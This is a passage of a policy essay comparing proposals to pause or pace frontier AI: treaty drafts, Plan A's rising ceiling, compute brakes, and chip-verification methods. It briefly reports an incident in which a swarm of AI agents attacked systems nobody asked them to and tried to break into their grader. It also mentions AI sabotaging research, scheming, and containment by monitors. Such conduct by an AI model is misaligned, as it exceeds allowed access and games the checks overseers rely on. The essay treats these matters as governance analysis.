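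The United States and China would sign first and try to bring in everyone else. The drafters guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't make others stop, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries that stayed out would struggle to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The prohibition would still apply to them, and members could respond to a superintelligence project anywhere with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

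The agreement has no end date, but its members would hold a review conference every three years. The drafters suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a settled consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, so quick success in alignment would not necessarily end the halt.

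No particular event triggers the halt. The drafters sketch six stages as an illustration, not a recommendation. The United States and China begin by counting their own chips and promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then share confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they negotiate limits and test methods of inspection before the agreement takes effect. In the fifth stage, the world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. The halt ends in the sixth, when the world builds superintelligence safely.

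This gradual start fits badly with the drafters' argument for haste, because nothing in the first three stages stops anybody from training a more capable system. They insist that a halt should come before anyone has AI that can do a substantial part of AI research, because inspectors would then have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is far harder. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing models were not obviously that capable.

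That judgment already looks dated. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a government that signed the draft today would also need rules for what existing models may work on, and would have to qualify the promise that current services could continue.

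### Plan A: a stop, then a rising ceiling

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends Plan A and presents it as a year-by-year story. In the story, the United States makes wise choices, while other countries behave as the six authors think they really would.

By 2028 AI dominates the American presidential election. In 2029, after several alarms, the US government concludes that it cannot control the technology while the race lasts, and it proposes a joint regime to China. Each country declares its chips and moves nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other can audit. While they negotiate the details, nobody anywhere trains new models, though people keep using existing ones.

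Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train AI and sell it to people everywhere. They have to publish their research so that dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders, but the weights of the best models stay private.

Plan A and the MIRI draft take almost exactly opposite positions on publishing research. MIRI's rules would make it illegal for a researcher to publish a much better way of training general-purpose AI, while Plan A would make it illegal for a company to keep one secret. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that openness would let people learn what is scary and stop doing it. Outsiders can object to a dangerous method only if they know about it. A company also has less reason to look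 for a shortcut if its rivals will have it immediately.

A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this is backwards. He argues that AI has advanced so fast largely because researchers published their discoveries, including the transformer, and that the best available way to slow it would be to stop them from publishing. A co-author of the plan replies that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to harsher rules if the political will appears. Another participant asks what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method. Either could then use it in secret, and the other couldn't find out. This is awkward for anyone who wants the two governments to share discoveries privately, but less so for MIRI, which wants nobody to make the discovery at all.

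The ceiling on AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most gifted human experts. *Introducing Plan A* gives two reasons for stopping there. Such systems would still resemble today's, so today's alignment techniques might more or less work on them. If the techniques failed, guards and monitoring could probably still keep the systems inside their data centres, whereas trying to contain a superintelligence this way would be hopeless. Millions or even billions of these AIs would then work on alignment, starting with whether people can trust the AIs doing the research.

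Alexander speaks of spending about ten years this way. The story's timeline allows closer to five, because people in it hand some powers of government to AI around 2040. The exact dates matter little, since Plan A would let the hold continue until alignment was solved.

In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox describe a slowdown in which the economy still roughly doubles every year. After five years, it would be about 32 times as large. Plan A would give alignment researchers much more time than they would otherwise have, but courts, schools and parliaments would have to absorb more change in those five years than their predecessors did in a century.

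### Plan S, and why its authors prefer Plan A

The same group describes several alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading American developers use up their lead on safety work. In Plan D, the race continues, and in Plan S, all AI development is shut down.

In the group's favourite version of Plan S, countries would stop making the most advanced AI more capable, then resume after several years of thinking, with a safer route worked out. This resembles MIRI's halt, but its conditions for restarting are much less detailed.

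The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a full stop to break down. *Introducing Plan A* cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The project thinks that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race, and that if the time is going to run out, people should use it to make progress.

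They also worry about hidden chips. They estimate that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under a full stop, that project would catch up while everyone else made no progress, whereas under Plan A the monitored projects would also be advancing. Meanwhile, chips and methods would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on a university department's equipment.

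The hidden 1.5% of chips gives a reason to distrust long halts in general, but it does not clearly favour Plan A over a halt that includes research. A secret project needs methods as well as hardware, and Plan A would publish the methods. Partly for this reason, Plan A would keep the weights private, but a hidden laboratory would still get a free and continuous supply of the world's best research. Under MIRI's rules, the laboratory would have to invent everything itself, with chips that were not improving.

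The authors consider the choice between Plan A and Plan S close. They think people should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to last and doubt that more capable AI would help much with safety research early on. One author wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S, but he thinks Plan A might at least turn up evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full stop. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as saying that people who work on alignment with the help of AI will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest finding would be that modern methods cannot safely produce superintelligence, and that most people would rather push on than hear it.

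Supporters of a very long halt also have to explain how people would use the time. One commenter on the announcement suggests raising human intelligence, so that wiser people can make the decision. The author who replies thinks it almost impossible to do this for the whole population within 30 years, and unlikely even within 60. He adds that if only a few people were enhanced, they might race to superintelligence faster. The commenter would presumably reply that 60 years is a reasonable time to wait. But rival states seem unlikely to keep an agreement that long for such a distant benefit, so the case for Plan A seems stronger here.

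### Pacing American companies first

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project proposed four ways the government could start domestically, in *How to pace the US frontier*. They describe the proposals as tentative, the product of less than a week's work.

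The simplest option is a temporary pause. A company could use all its chips to serve outside customers and none to improve its models, including models it keeps for internal use. Lifland and colleagues count this as pacing, although it stops progress outright. They think the government could order it today with very little preparation, and they intend it as a stopgap.

A milder rule would require each company to devote, say, at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell whether a given experiment makes AI safer or only more capable, so instead of relying on their judgment, the company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety share. Few companies would want to use that share for valuable secret work if they had to publish it.

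Fixed percentages would not restrain development for long. Suppose a company had been using half its chips to develop better models, and its stock of chips quadruples each year, as Gan assumes in the model described earlier. Cutting that share from 50% to 5% reduces its development work tenfold. But after about 20 months the company has ten times as many chips, and 5% of them provide as much computing power as 50% did before. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government measure what the best models can do and adjust the percentages as it learns.

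As an alternative to dividing up the chips, they propose letting companies use AI to help with AI research only if that AI finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This rule targets the feedback that drives an intelligence explosion, because an improvement could not speed up research until nine months had passed. Progress could still be very fast, but infinitely many doublings could not fit into two years, as they do in the toy model without the wait. The wait would also delay when an AI could sabotage the research or shape its successor to suit itself.

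Their ideal is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would keep it below a set ceiling. A company could then move quickly where it had a good safety argument, and rivals would have a reason to agree on safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. The weakness is that risk estimates depend on judgment, which gives an incompetent or malicious government a lot of discretion.

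To illustrate the kind of ceiling they have in mind, Lifland and colleagues mention an existential risk of less than 1% a month. A company that stayed right at that ceiling would run a risk of about 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. The limit could make sense for a short emergency, but it would be far too permissive as a standing rule.

All of this would bind only American companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They want an international arrangement to take over as early as possible.

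### What Amodei offers and what he asks for

Amodei also uses the word "pacing", in a narrower sense. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each model and let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

Amodei changed his mind because of the speed-up since the summer and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

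Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to one of them in September 2026. It promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so they can check its safety practices and examine how it trains its models. Amodei wants governments to require the same of the other leading companies.

The other two steps depend on other companies and on governments. In one, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, though some forms of agreement would be illegal without government help. In the other, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Anthropic therefore committed by itself only to inspection and asked others to join in the steps that would slow development. Inspection is useful because a promise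 to go slower means little unless outsiders can check it, but giving evaluators full access does not itself limit how fast a company moves.

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. By then the embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Amodei says the company has also taken first steps towards voluntarily following the whole framework and hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, it can reverse them if a competitor pulls ahead.

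He still rejects a pause. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on China while talking to it about safety. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The restraint he favours lets leading AI companies, including his own, carry on, which is a reason to read him carefully but doesn't make him wrong.

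His best argument is that a pause would now give researchers time to study models that can teach them about dangerous AI. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the day could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is another case of dependent learning. Soares could accept his argument about 2023 and still reply that a year or two of studying today's models will show only how much work remains.

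### A brake on the world's computing power

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wrote in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) that he would first try liability rules, which make people pay for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the world to be able to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

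In the more advanced version, every industrial-scale AI chip would contain a component that lets it run only if it receives new signatures from three international bodies each week. The same signatures would work for all chips, so the three bodies could not switch off only one country's data centres, and no government could secretly exempt its own. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

The cut in computing power would be brief, but it would disrupt ordinary users more than anything in the MIRI draft. MIRI's rules treat training a new model differently from running an old one, a distinction Buterin's signatures do not make. A hospital's AI service would therefore shut down along with the most reckless training run. Governments would know this and might hesitate until very late. Safety researchers would also lose most of their computing power, just when Amodei and the AI Futures Project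 want them to be running experiments on the most capable models available. But the cut would give people time to argue, legislate and prepare, which may be what an emergency requires.

Nobody could use the brake soon, because the chips already in data centres lack the component. MIRI mentions similar locks as a possible addition to its draft agreement, and thinks versions secure enough to resist a competent state would take another two to five years to develop.

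Limits on computing power could also work slowly, without an emergency. Someone who worked on the presentation of Plan A would have preferred a variant in which research continues but governments keep chips scarce. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, he guesses that this alone might often gain 15 to 30 years. His variant would avoid policing what researchers say to each other. But at the historical rate of improvement in methods, 15 years would make a given amount of computing power about 14 million times as effective, so he must be counting on scarce chips to slow the research too. His other favourite is a version of Plan S that lasts more than 25 years.

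| Proposal | Duration | What stops, and for whom | Stated use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | No end date, possibly decades | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence; the US and China first, then all countries | Solving alignment; preparing for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power |
| Plan S | Several years, or more than 25 in one supporter's version | All gains in the most advanced AI, worldwide | Working out a safer route before resuming |
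| Plan A | From 2029 to about 2040, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | All new training for a time, then gains above a shared ceiling, worldwide | Alignment research by expert-level AI |
| US options of Lifland and colleagues | Until an international arrangement takes over | Anything from all capability gains to those that carry too much risk; American companies | Safety research and better institutions |
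| Steps proposed by Amodei | Perhaps a year or two of extra time | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up; companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Aligning and safeguarding models; public debate |
| Buterin's compute cut | One or two years | 90 to 99% of computing power, worldwide | Preparing for more capable AI |

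## How each side would know the other was complying

If two rivals agree to stop and neither can check on the other, one could cheat, and the honest side would lose its lead and might fall permanently behind. Both can see this before they sign, so each has a reason to cheat even if both would prefer that everybody stopped. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The report defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance.

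Companies have the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported that people at the leading laboratories want the government to help verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, because no company can credibly slow down alone.

The middle course also needs verification to be consistent with a realist view of governments. Realists expect governments to be self-interested, so they would expect a treaty that depended on good faith to fail. Scott Alexander accepts this in *Introducing Plan A* and wants a deal that benefits each side even if each expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

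### Following the chips

Anyone can copy data or a training method onto a small drive, so Plan A, the MIRI draft and the Oxford report all build their checks around the chips.

New chips are the easiest to control. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Alexander points out that all of them are in the two countries or in places closely tied to one of them. The two governments would order the manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they did.

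The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that stopping production of AI chips would be more robust than setting up a complicated system of technical verification, according to openparliament.ca. An inspector can confirm that a chip factory is idle far more easily than find out what a million chips are computing. But closing the factories would do nothing about the chips already sold.

Those chips are harder to account for, although the largest groups are easy to spot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes leading systems with more than 100,000 chips that use as much power as a medium-sized city. Governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 98.5% assumes that this tracing works.

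Nobody has attempted such a count, and public information would fall far short of that figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 systems but estimates that its dataset captures only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Governments would have to find the rest using powers researchers lack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists mandatory reporting, intelligence gathering, monitoring of electricity use, inspections at short notice and whistleblowers.

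Chips could also report their own location. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers about 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for its location checks, and cites an estimate that they would be accurate to about 20 miles at best. Such checks could reveal that somebody has smuggled a chip to another continent, but not whether the chip is in the licensed building or in a warehouse across town.

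Both countries would then move their chips to the licensed data centres that Plan A calls "whitesites". Harack and colleagues advise governments to start now to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, because it is easier to admit foreign inspectors to a building that holds no other secrets.

### Checking what the chips do

The same chip can train a new model or answer a customer's question, and an inspector walking between the racks would see no difference. The owner also has good reasons to refuse a closer look, because the machines may hold valuable model weights, private conversations or military plans. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

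They deliberately make the problem hard for themselves with four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking too.
- Better methods may quickly raise what a given amount of computing power can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

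Even so, they conclude that governments could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative inventions, and some with existing hardware. Any pause needs rules about what data centres compute. They don't consider such rules verifiable today, but think governments could verify them after a few years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices used for sensitive purposes, especially weapons. They also find that research and policy now can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security.

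The proposed solution relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from much larger files. Anyone who later receives a file can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody has altered it, but the string alone does not reveal the contents. A data centre would produce these strings for the code, data and models it used, and give them to the other side. The owner would later send the files to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and secured together. Computers there would match the files to the strings, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

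The strings could come from the AI chips themselves. Some leading chips offer "confidential computing", which lets a chip prove to an outsider what program it is running without exposing the data. Separate devices on the network cables could instead produce strings for all passing traffic. Harack and colleagues think governments might design and install off-chip devices of this kind within several months of focused work, but say nobody yet knows how hard or expensive the network version would be at full scale.

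New security features inside AI chips would take years to spread. They would also be hard to trust, because nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A Chinese official could not rule out that an American chip's new compliance feature was also a spying device. Network devices, by contrast, can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could make together or test more easily.

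Inspectors also need to check that the owner's records are true. One way is recomputation, which means choosing recorded jobs at random, repeating them on trusted machines and comparing the results. If 1% of the jobs in a log are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But recomputation cannot expose work that the owner never recorded, so inspectors need another way to detect undeclared computing.

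Measuring the electricity a chip draws may be one way to check compliance. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI, while it was idle, training a model or running one. He then fitted a detector to the permitted activities only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows in which the chip was training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he alternated training with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

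That is impressive for a sensor that needs no cooperation from the chip, but the test was small. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with one detector each would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish the real rate, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has shown that the method works across a large data centre. Kimpson also found that an operator who trains a model during the initial reference recording can make the detector miss later training without any warning, so inspectors would have to supervise that recording.

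A ban on all training is easier to verify than a limit on its size. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that chips only run permitted models from checking that training stays within agreed restrictions. Plan A would begin with the first and add the second later. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only checks. The warning is particularly relevant to Plan A because its ceiling rises in steps, and each step requires new training that has to be checkable.

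### What is ready in late 2026

| Technique | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Where large data centres are | In use, but reveals little about what the chips compute |
| Human inspectors | Whether a site is shut down | Quick to arrange; too unreliable to carry a detailed agreement alone |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia tool with no start date for location checks |
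| Confidential computing | What program a chip ran | Available on some leading chips; resistance to state attackers uncertain |
| Network devices and recomputation | Whether the records are true | Pilot on one rack |
| Current sensors | Whether a chip is training | Small experiment |
| Neutral data centre | Whether secret files follow the rules | Proposal |

The pilot belongs to Amodo, a hardware firm, whose *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes a test site run by a start-up, Lucid Computing. A government-funded team there tries to defeat verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has an obvious interest in promoting this technology, so tests controlled by a hostile team are more reassuring than another demonstration by the builders. The field is still small. A little over 100 people came to a May 2026 research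 meeting on techniques from confidential computing to physical sensors, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*.

Alexander, who has recommended grants to groups building these tools, wrote in July 2026 that they would take one to two years to get ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that because of this delay, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Once ready, the tools would let the data centres turn back on.

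Governments could already verify a halt that cuts power to data centres, because a data centre without power cannot train anything. They cannot yet verify a selective halt that stops training but lets a hospital keep its AI service. Until the tools to do that exist, a pause would disrupt far more than its supporters intend, and governments will be more reluctant to agree to one.

Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that he does not expect governments to turn against rapid AI development merely because verification is possible. He argues for doing the research anyway, because if leaders suddenly came to see AI as an extreme danger, they would have little time to invent verification equipment.

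### Watching research

The ban on certain research is the hardest part of the MIRI draft to check, because chips leave traces in sales records and electricity use, while a few people working at a whiteboard leave almost none. The draft would rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, among other methods. These could well expose a programme with hundreds of employees, some of them unhappy, but would be much less likely to catch a small group that kept quiet.

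The AI Futures Project wants laboratories to publish their work openly. This would make a dangerous line of work easier to notice, but it could not prove that a laboratory had published everything.

Monitoring chips can help with both approaches, because researchers usually have to test an idea before they know that it works, and large tests need a lot of computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they use all their chips, and outside auditors to check the reports. He argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching chips off depends on such audited reports. Even a rule that isn't about chips, such as a delay before a company may use its newest AI internally, fails if the company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

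In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that a company log every job with its user, its time, the type of chip and, depending on the job, the model or the code and data. People and AI systems would sort the jobs by purpose, and an auditor would verify the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Work that makes AI both safer and more capable would count as capabilities research, so a company could not excuse such work by pointing to its safety benefits. The company would also publish descriptions of a random sample of the projects it had classed as harmless, perhaps 30 at a time.

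Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat in a real slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the rule. If the error is six percentage points of the company's total, it is larger than the entire 5% left for general development under Lifland and his colleagues' fixed shares. A company could then double that work without the auditors being able to prove it. The same error matters less in one of Dean and Larsen's examples of pacing, where capabilities research gets 20% of the total.

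### How far a secret project could get

A government might sign the agreement and open its declared data centres to inspection, but keep another one hidden. Plan A estimates that such a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It gives the project around a 10% chance of reaching AI at the level of top human experts, undetected, before 2040. It estimates that the deal is about five times as likely to dissolve or badly decay by then, and so treats open collapse as the greater concern.

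These forecasts come from people who favour the plan. *Additional Research for Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a current best guess with substantial uncertainty, and says that many team members had different intuitions.

The modelled project has the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. But if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the project could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. That is a hundred times the size at which the MIRI draft would ban a run.

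A project on this scale would also have to stay hidden for a long time. At 700 watts each, 500,000 H100s would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, although newer chips do the same work with less power. Everyone working on the project would have to keep it secret. It would also struggle to get help from the expert-level AI systems that Plan A allows, because monitors would check what people used them for. Even if inspectors and spies had only a 20% chance of finding the project each year, it would have about an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years.

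The project's progress in those years depends mostly on how fast its methods improve. If they improved threefold a year, the rate the MIRI drafters cite, a project with a thirtyfold disadvantage would reach the laboratories' old position in just over three years. After ten years, each of its chips would achieve as much as 59,000 did at the start. Plan A says an intelligence explosion would take the project more than a decade, which can be right only if the project's methods improve far more slowly than the industry's have.

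The estimate has some basis. A small isolated team with few chips can run fewer experiments. Plan A would also raise capabilities mainly by adding chips rather than by using new methods, partly so that a secret project has less to copy. This partly answers the worry that Plan A's open research would help cheaters. But if someone publishes a much better training method anyway, the estimate could suddenly become badly wrong.

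### Why checking gets harder with time

The same arithmetic limits how long any pause can remain verifiable. Let N be the number of chips that a dangerous project needs today, and n the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably find. If better methods and better chips together reduce the number needed by a factor of g each year, inspectors lose the ability to rule out a dangerous project after this many years:

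T = ln(N/n) / ln(g)

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips and inspectors can find any cluster of more than 1,000. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the project will fit in a cluster that inspectors could miss after a little over four years. If chips also improve by 40% a year, that will take just over three years.

Better inspection adds little time. If inspectors learn to find clusters of 100 chips, they gain only about two more years at the threefold rate. If governments instead slow the combined improvement to 20% a year, inspectors have about 25 years even with their original methods. This difference is the best argument for the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. Krueger's factory closures would also help, because they would stop hardware from improving.

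Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumptions allow for rapid progress in methods and for training spread over small data centres, so their schemes can survive some of this decay, but only if inspection extends to smaller and smaller sites. They also mention an exception to chip-based control, which is that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Governments may have to regulate those consumer chips or limit what they can do. If dangerous training ever fits on a few gaming computers, a treaty would require inspectors in people's homes, and the same powers would let a government spy on its citizens.

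Alexander concludes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no deal can work without trust. He thinks that stopping technical progress entirely would require authoritarian-looking measures or a general economic slowdown, so he would use the time a deal gains within a decade or two. The MIRI drafters allow for a much longer pause and accept the tighter control. In both cases, an agreement needs to start early, because each year of unrestricted progress beforehand shortens the period in which compliance can be checked.

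### Who decides what the evidence means

If working sensors show that a data centre's power use does not match its records, someone must still decide whether the mismatch is a bookkeeping error or a sign of a secret programme, and that person may badly want it to be an error.

One critic's main objection to Plan A is that, in the plan's own account of how it might fail, the monitoring mostly works but the people involved fail in their roles. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials underestimate a system's dangers because they want their project to succeed, and a leader convinces himself that it is time to push ahead.

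Amodo cites Project Vela, the American programme to detect nuclear tests, as an inspiration for AI verification. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light off southern Africa, the pattern a nuclear explosion produces. A White House panel concluded that the signal was probably not from an explosion, but many government scientists and intelligence analysts disagreed. A secret test by a friendly country would have been very awkward for President Carter, and historians still argue about what caused the flash.

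Defenders of Plan A can reply that it depends on incentives, not on honest officials. A side that expects to lose more than it gains by cheating has less to hide. The critic accepts this for things inspectors can count, such as chips, but says incentives cannot stop people from reading ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them. He proposes a public standard of conduct that would commit leaders to tell the truth and admit mistakes. A realist would not want to rely on that, because the officials most likely to break the standard have already convinced themselves that they are keeping it.

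Giving the evidence to somebody with the opposite bias is safer. The MIRI draft specifically provides for the United States and China to verify compliance independently, so Chinese inspectors would judge American data and American inspectors would judge Chinese data. Negotiators can also agree on some responses in advance. Harack and colleagues ask whether automated checks would be enough for a given agreement, with human judgment kept for ambiguous cases. Automatic responses leave officials less room for excuses, but if the equipment produces many false alarms, these responses could wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping.

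Inspectors from opposing sides are most useful when the dispute is over whether one side has cheated, and less so when Plan A's two governments have to decide whether AI is safe enough to raise the ceiling. Both governments would want the medicines and economic growth that a higher ceiling could bring, so both would be tempted to accept a weak safety argument, and neither side's inspectors would have much reason to object. Publishing the research helps more here, because scientists who gain nothing from a higher ceiling could examine the same evidence and say publicly that it is inadequate.

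## Keeping the power to undo: shutdown, deterrence and the danger of stored-up capability

If two governments accept a weak safety argument and raise the ceiling too soon, they will want to reverse the decision. Supporters of the middle course promise that they can, but "reversible" has several meanings in this debate, and an arrangement that secures one kind of reversibility can undermine another.

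### Restarting, withdrawing and going back

A pause is reversible if the countries that stopped can start again. This is usually easy because they still have the chips, the engineers and the published methods. It may even be too easy. Under Plan S, a shutdown sketched by the AI Futures Project, chip factories could keep growing, and a commenter on the project's announcement calls this a mistake. After decades of cheaper and better chips, a country that left the deal could develop AI much faster than anyone could have before the deal.

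Withdrawing an AI system is harder once people rely on it. A company can switch off a model that runs only in its own data centres, but perhaps nobody will be willing to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains that as businesses and public services hand more of their work to AI, people lose the skills to do that work themselves. Eventually, switching the AI off would be like shutting down the power grid.

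Another commenter on the announcement imagines how a mistake could become entrenched under Plan A. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter, and complain that the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct the method. The American regulator raises this with its Indian counterpart, but by the time they make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Later, researchers find hints that models trained this way are more likely to scheme. The American president now has to threaten other leaders with war over a slightly worse score on a technical test. Nobody in the story makes a decision that feels irreversible, and every step before the last is the kind of small adjustment that Lindblom recommended.

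"Reversible" can also refer to the balance between rivals, meaning that if the deal fails, each side can return to roughly the position it had before signing. Governments will care about this most, because a country that expects a failed deal to leave it weaker, or in a more dangerous race, has a good reason not to sign. Plan A contains an unusual device for making that return possible.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

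Under Plan A, the world would build huge numbers of new chips during the 2030s, so a race that began after the deal collapsed would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that the solution is to ensure the new data centres do not outlast the deal. Countries would keep the chips they had at the start and lose everything built since.

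The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. It has an electronic part and a geographical part:

- The United States and China would both have access to kill switches in the new data centres. American chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States.
- The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada.

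The plan relies on location because either side might secretly disable a kill switch. Kokotajlo cheerfully calls the swap "very dumb" and "non-technical". If the deal broke down, each country's forces could easily seize the other's sites. Knowing this, each owner would wreck its own chips rather than let the enemy have them.

Buterin's worldwide brake also relies on regular permission, but it would stop every country's chips at once. Plan A, by design, gives each rival power over the other's chips.

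Kokotajlo describes compute destruction as a fail-safe and thinks governments could carry out Plan A without it, at greater risk. His main argument is that letting either side destroy the chips without a war might be less dangerous than the alternative. If a conflict over Taiwan ended the inspections, each country would fear that the other had started racing to superintelligence, and without that option they might fire missiles at each other's data centres.

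The swap has practical problems. One commenter on the announcement says Mongolia's electricity grid is about two gigawatts, roughly twice what he thinks a single leading training run uses. An author replies that the new data centres would come with new power stations. A critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* does not think Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz doubts that this is an especially hard part of the problem, as long as Canada benefits economically.

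### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They believe a form of mutual deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), already exists without any treaty. A state that aggressively pursues dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals could start by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run or attack a data centre's power supply over the internet, and bomb the data centre if that failed.

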